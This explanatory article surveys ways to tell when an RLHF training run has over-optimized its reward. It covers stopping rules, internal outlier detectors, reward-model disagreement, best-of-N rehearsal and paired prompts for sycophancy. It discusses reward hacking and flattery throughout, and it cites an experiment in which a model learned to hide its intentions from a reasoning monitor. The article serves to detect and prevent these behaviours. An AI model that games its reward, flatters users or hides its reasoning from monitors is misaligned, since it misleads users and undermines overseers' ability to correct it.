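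## How can a team tell that a run has gone too far?

A team can tell that a run has gone too far only by checking the model against a measure other than its training reward, because that proxy reward keeps rising during over-optimization, even on new prompts. In *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF, Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on held-out ones.

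### Repeated declines on an outside test

In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose a stopping rule for shared computing platforms. The platform regularly tests each model on a benchmark that is not used in the reward. If the score falls twice in a row, the platform stops the run and keeps the best checkpoint.

The test of the rule used simulated training runs, not real ones. In 60% of the simulated RLHF runs, quality peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell, while in the rest it kept rising.

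| Stopping rule | Failing runs caught | False alarms on healthy runs |
|---|---|---|
| Two declines in a row | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Fixed point, 50% or 65% of the way through | 100% | 64.5% |

The fixed-point rule stops every RLHF run, so its false-alarm rate on healthy RLHF runs must be 100%. The 64.5% figure apparently includes other kinds of fine-tuning jobs, which that rule never stops. On healthy RLHF runs alone, the false-alarm rate for the two-decline rule would be about 2%.

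The rule works less well when test scores are noisier. When the random error in each score had a standard deviation of 5 points, the rule caught 89% of failing runs, with 7% false alarms. At 12 points, it caught 70%, with 14% false alarms. Testing every 5% of the run saved 24% of the planned computing time, while testing every 30% saved less than 1%.

Real runs may give more false alarms, because quality often levels off instead of rising steadily. If true quality is flat and the errors are independent, any three consecutive scores are equally likely to come in any order, so they fall twice in a row one time in six. Over six tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 52%. Ignoring declines smaller than the test's margin of error would reduce these alarms but delay some useful stops.

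The rule also misses any harm that the benchmark doesn't measure. A mathematics test won't reveal flattery, and scores on a chat benchmark whose judge favors long answers may keep rising as answers get too long.

### Signals from inside the models

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, look for answers unlike any the reference model usually gives. Their reward model compresses each answer into a list of 128 or 256 numbers, and its training discourages it from keeping information that doesn't help predict raters' choices. The detector then works in three steps:

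1. Compute the average μ and the covariance matrix Σ of these lists for the reference model's answers.
2. For each answer s from the model in training, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance, d² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ). This measures how far the answer lies from the average, relative to how much the reference answers vary in that direction.
3. Flag the answer if a normal distribution would put fewer than 1% of reference answers that far out, and track the share of answers flagged.

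When an ordinary reward model supplied the reward, the flagged share stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. Miao and colleagues used this rise to decide when to stop training Llama 2 7B. On two sets of prompts, the model stopped early had a substantially higher win rate than one trained to the end, and it also beat a model trained with a KL penalty. They tested early stopping only on this language model, with GPT-4 as the judge.

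The detector requires a special reward model, because outliers in an ordinary reward model did not reliably indicate reward hacking. The validation used GPT-4 to check for repetition, excessive caution and irrelevant answers, but not sycophancy.

The detector could miss a bias that is already common in the reference model. Suppose one of the numbers records whether an answer flatters the user. If 30% of reference answers do, a flattering answer is 1.5 standard deviations from the average, below the 2.6 needed for a flag. Training could then raise the share of flattering answers to 98% without setting off the detector. If only 1% of reference answers flatter, a flattering answer is about 10 standard deviations from the average, and the detector would flag it.

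*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys detection methods, including a signal called energy loss that takes less compute because it needs no extra model. It tracks the total size of the activations in the language model's final layer, ignoring their signs, so a team needs access to those activations. An earlier study found that this total drops sharply during reward hacking, which suggests that the model's answers no longer depend on the prompt and instead follow a template that scores well. Energy loss would probably miss sycophancy, because an answer tailored to the user's opinion depends heavily on the prompt.

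Because reward models tend to disagree about unfamiliar answers, a team can also score each checkpoint with several of them and watch for a rise in the standard deviation of their scores. The team may have to train the extra models at added expense, since *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that organizations typically train only one reward model per domain. Miao and colleagues used ensembles only to change the reward, so their results don't show how well disagreement works as a stopping signal.

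According to Lambert, Anthropic used a simpler version with two preference models. It split its preference data in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter model on each half, and optimized the language model against only one of them. If that model's score keeps rising while the other's stalls, the language model is exploiting errors specific to the first. But both halves reflect the same raters, so a preference the raters share raises both scores.

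Evaluator stress tests, which Wang and colleagues also describe, can expose some shared preferences. The team changes an answer's formatting, separately damages its content, and compares the effects on the reward. If the formatting change affects the reward more, recent gains in reward may come from presentation. The test needs no new ratings, but it assumes that the formatting change adds nothing useful.

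These signals become less trustworthy if a team trains against them. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model learned to hide its intentions after a monitor of its written reasoning became part of training. Penalizing a signal can still help. Miao and colleagues, for example, improved their models by penalizing the Mahalanobis distance. But a team that penalizes a signal needs a different one to check the result.

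### A stopping point from an angle

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule from a limit on how far the proxy can differ from the true reward. The paper represents a model as a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each situation. Average reward is then a linear function of position, so each reward has a direction in which it rises fastest. The angle θ between the directions for the proxy and the true reward measures how much the two rewards differ.

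At first, training can move straight in the proxy's direction. Eventually it reaches a boundary, because no probability can fall below zero, and has to continue along that boundary at some angle φ to the proxy's direction. If both rewards have length 1, each unit of distance adds cos φ to the proxy reward. In two dimensions, the true reward's direction may lie on either side of the proxy's, so the worst-case change in true reward is cos(φ + θ). This becomes negative when φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, which is the same as

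cos φ < sin θ

The team should stop when the proxy gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ. For example, if θ is at most 26.6 degrees, the threshold is 0.45.

| Angle φ | Proxy gain | True gain, worst case | True gain, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 50° | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.92 |
| 70° | 0.34 | −0.11 | 0.73 |

The rule stops training before the 70-degree stretch because the true reward could fall there. If the true reward lies on the other side of the proxy, stopping early gives up a large gain.

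Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids that an agent has to cross. Without it, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. The rule prevented every such fall but lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. They recommend it mainly for cases where avoiding a decline is essential.

### Could a rater-bias estimate supply the angle?

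In a simple case, it could. Take the earlier trade-off example, in which the proxy is quality plus a bias of strength κ toward some feature, or q + κf. If q and f have directions at right angles and of equal length, then

tan θ = κ

In the example, a bias of 0.5 gives an angle of 26.6 degrees. A second, independent bias of the same size would raise the angle to 35.3 degrees and the stopping threshold from 0.45 to 0.58. A team that missed the second bias would train too long, and the rule's guarantee would no longer hold.

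A bias estimate also gives the direction of the error, which the angle rule doesn't use. A team can use that direction to subtract the bias from the reward. The angle then has to cover only the remaining errors. These include errors in the bias estimate itself, so that estimate alone can't provide a safe limit. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle directly from an expensive measure of true reward, such as expert judgment.

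The rule is also hard to apply to language models. Measuring the distance between two checkpoints would require the probability of every possible answer. Raters' log-odds don't give the angle directly, because the angle depends on the geometry of all the models that training could reach. Nobody has yet shown that the rule works for choosing a language model checkpoint.

### Rehearsing with best-of-N

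Before training, a team can use best-of-N on the reference model to forecast which behaviors will grow. It samples a set of answers to each prompt, scores them with the reward model and labels the behavior of interest. One set of M answers is enough to estimate the result for every N up to M. Out of all possible groups of N answers, the share in which the answer ranked j from the bottom comes out on top is

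C(j − 1, N − 1) / C(M, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose that three of eight answers agree with a user's false belief, and that they rank third, sixth and eighth from the bottom. The forecast share of agreeing answers is 37.5% at N = 1, 50% at N = 2 and 64% at N = 4. At N = 8 it is 100%, but that figure depends on a single answer, so M should be much larger than the largest N of interest.

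Shapira and colleagues confirmed only the direction of the change in sycophancy with their best-of-N test. They did not test whether best-of-N predicts the size of the change during training or the checkpoint at which the change becomes unacceptable.

A best-of-N rehearsal covers only the mild end of training. With 64 samples, it reaches about 3 nats of KL divergence, while reaching 20 nats would take more than a billion. In *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025), a model learned to write code that draws pictures. The paper estimates by extrapolation that matching the gains from 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning would take about a million samples. An earlier study of mathematics put the number at only 100 to 1,000, so how much training a rehearsal covers depends on the task.

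A best-of-N rehearsal can look excellent even when the reward gaps between answers are too small for training to make much progress, because best-of-N uses only the ranking of answers. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that a reward model with a perfect ranking is always optimal for best-of-N, however small its gaps.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) brings best-of-N sampling closer to RLHF by drawing N at random, as 1 plus a Poisson-distributed number. The resulting KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average proxy reward. A team can therefore imitate many training strengths without training a model for each. The result assumes that rewards are evenly spread between 0 and 1. Converting scores to percentiles achieves that but discards the size of the gaps between scores,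 so the method can still miss the effect of a few exceptionally high scores.

HedgeTune chooses N in best-of-N sampling by using a sample of answers with both proxy and true rewards to find the value with the highest true reward. It can't detect a bias if the "true" rewards come from the same biased raters.

Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem under which the true reward can change direction at most once as N rises, but it can change more than once. Suppose the only good answers are those between the 60th and 90th percentiles of proxy reward and those in the top 0.5%. The chance of picking a good answer rises from 31% at N = 1 to 54% at N = 5, falls to 23% at N = 50, then rises to 99% at N = 1,000. A team should therefore test several widely spaced values of N before deciding where the true reward peaks.

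Softer selection can also limit over-optimization. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested robot-control models with N = 75 and found that moderate softening improved results, but no single setting was best on both measures under every type of error.

### Revealing a bias that raters share

Suppose a late checkpoint gives worse answers than an early one, which lowers its log-odds of being preferred by 0.2, but also flatters the user, which raises those log-odds by 0.41 among raters. Raters will prefer the late checkpoint 55% of the time, since −0.2 + 0.41 = 0.21, while experts who are indifferent to flattery will prefer it only 45% of the time. OpenAI's user tests of the April 2025 GPT-4o update may have gone wrong in this way.

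Expert labels can show that a run has gone too far if the experts compare the same pairs of answers as the raters, without knowing which checkpoint produced each answer. A growing gap between the experts' and raters' preferences suggests that training is reinforcing something only the raters like. Experts are expensive, and they may share some of the raters' tastes.

Questions with known answers can be scored without relying on anyone's taste. A team can use them to tell whether a checkpoint has become less accurate, but not why, and they don't cover matters of opinion or style.

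Paired prompts isolate the effect of the user's opinion. The team asks each question once neutrally and once with a wrong answer that the user tentatively suggests, as in Shapira and colleagues' prompts. If accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, the suggestion caused the difference. For questions without a known answer, such as how good an essay is, the user can express approval in one prompt and disapproval in the other, and the model's assessment should stay much the same.

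Pairing also makes the test more precise. Suppose that, among 500 questions, the suggestion turns a right answer wrong on 12% and a wrong answer right on 2%. The estimated 10-point drop in accuracy then has a standard error of 1.6 points, compared with 2.7 points if each condition used a separate set of 500 questions. But paired prompts won't detect excessive length, or flattery that appears whatever opinion the user states.

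### A procedure for choosing a checkpoint

These methods can be combined into one procedure. Researchers have tested some of the steps separately, but not the whole.

1. Set limits before training. Decide how large a drop in accuracy a user's wrong suggestion may cause, and how long answers may become. Keep some test questions for the final choice. Untested as a way to choose training strength.
2. Rehearse with best-of-N on the reference model, and add a test for any unwanted behavior that grows. Shapira and colleagues tested the forecast of direction, but nobody has tested it as a forecast of when to stop.
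3. Save and test a checkpoint every 5% to 10% of the run. Use each checkpoint's own answers, and include known-answer questions and paired prompts. Researchers have used these tests to measure sycophancy, but not to choose when to stop.
4. Pause the run if quality falls twice in a row or a bias measure crosses its limit. Zhang and colleagues tested the two-decline rule only in a simulator. The bias limit is untested.
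5. Treat a jump in an internal signal as a reason to test sooner, and don't treat a quiet signal as proof of safety. Miao and colleagues tested stopping on their outlier signal with one language model.
6. Have experts compare the best two or three checkpoints, then retest the winner on the reserved questions. The retest guards against a lucky score. Untested as part of a stopping procedure.

The table shows how the choice might work, using invented figures and a limit of 15 points on the drop in accuracy.

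| Checkpoint | Raters prefer it to the starting model | Accuracy, neutral question | Accuracy, wrong suggestion | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 70% | 60% | 10 |
| 1 | 58% | 74% | 63% | 11 |
| 2 | 64% | 77% | 62% | 15 |
| 3 | 68% | 78% | 55% | 23 |
| 4 | 71% | 77% | 46% | 31 |

The team would choose checkpoint 4 if it went by raters' votes and checkpoint 3 if it went by neutral accuracy. Under the limit, it would choose checkpoint 2, which has nearly the same neutral accuracy as checkpoint 3 and resists wrong suggestions much better. Applying the two-decline rule to neutral accuracy would not have stopped this run, because neutral accuracy fell only once. If checkpoint 1 had exceeded the limit, the team would have little to gain from stopping earlier and should correct the labels or the reward before training again.
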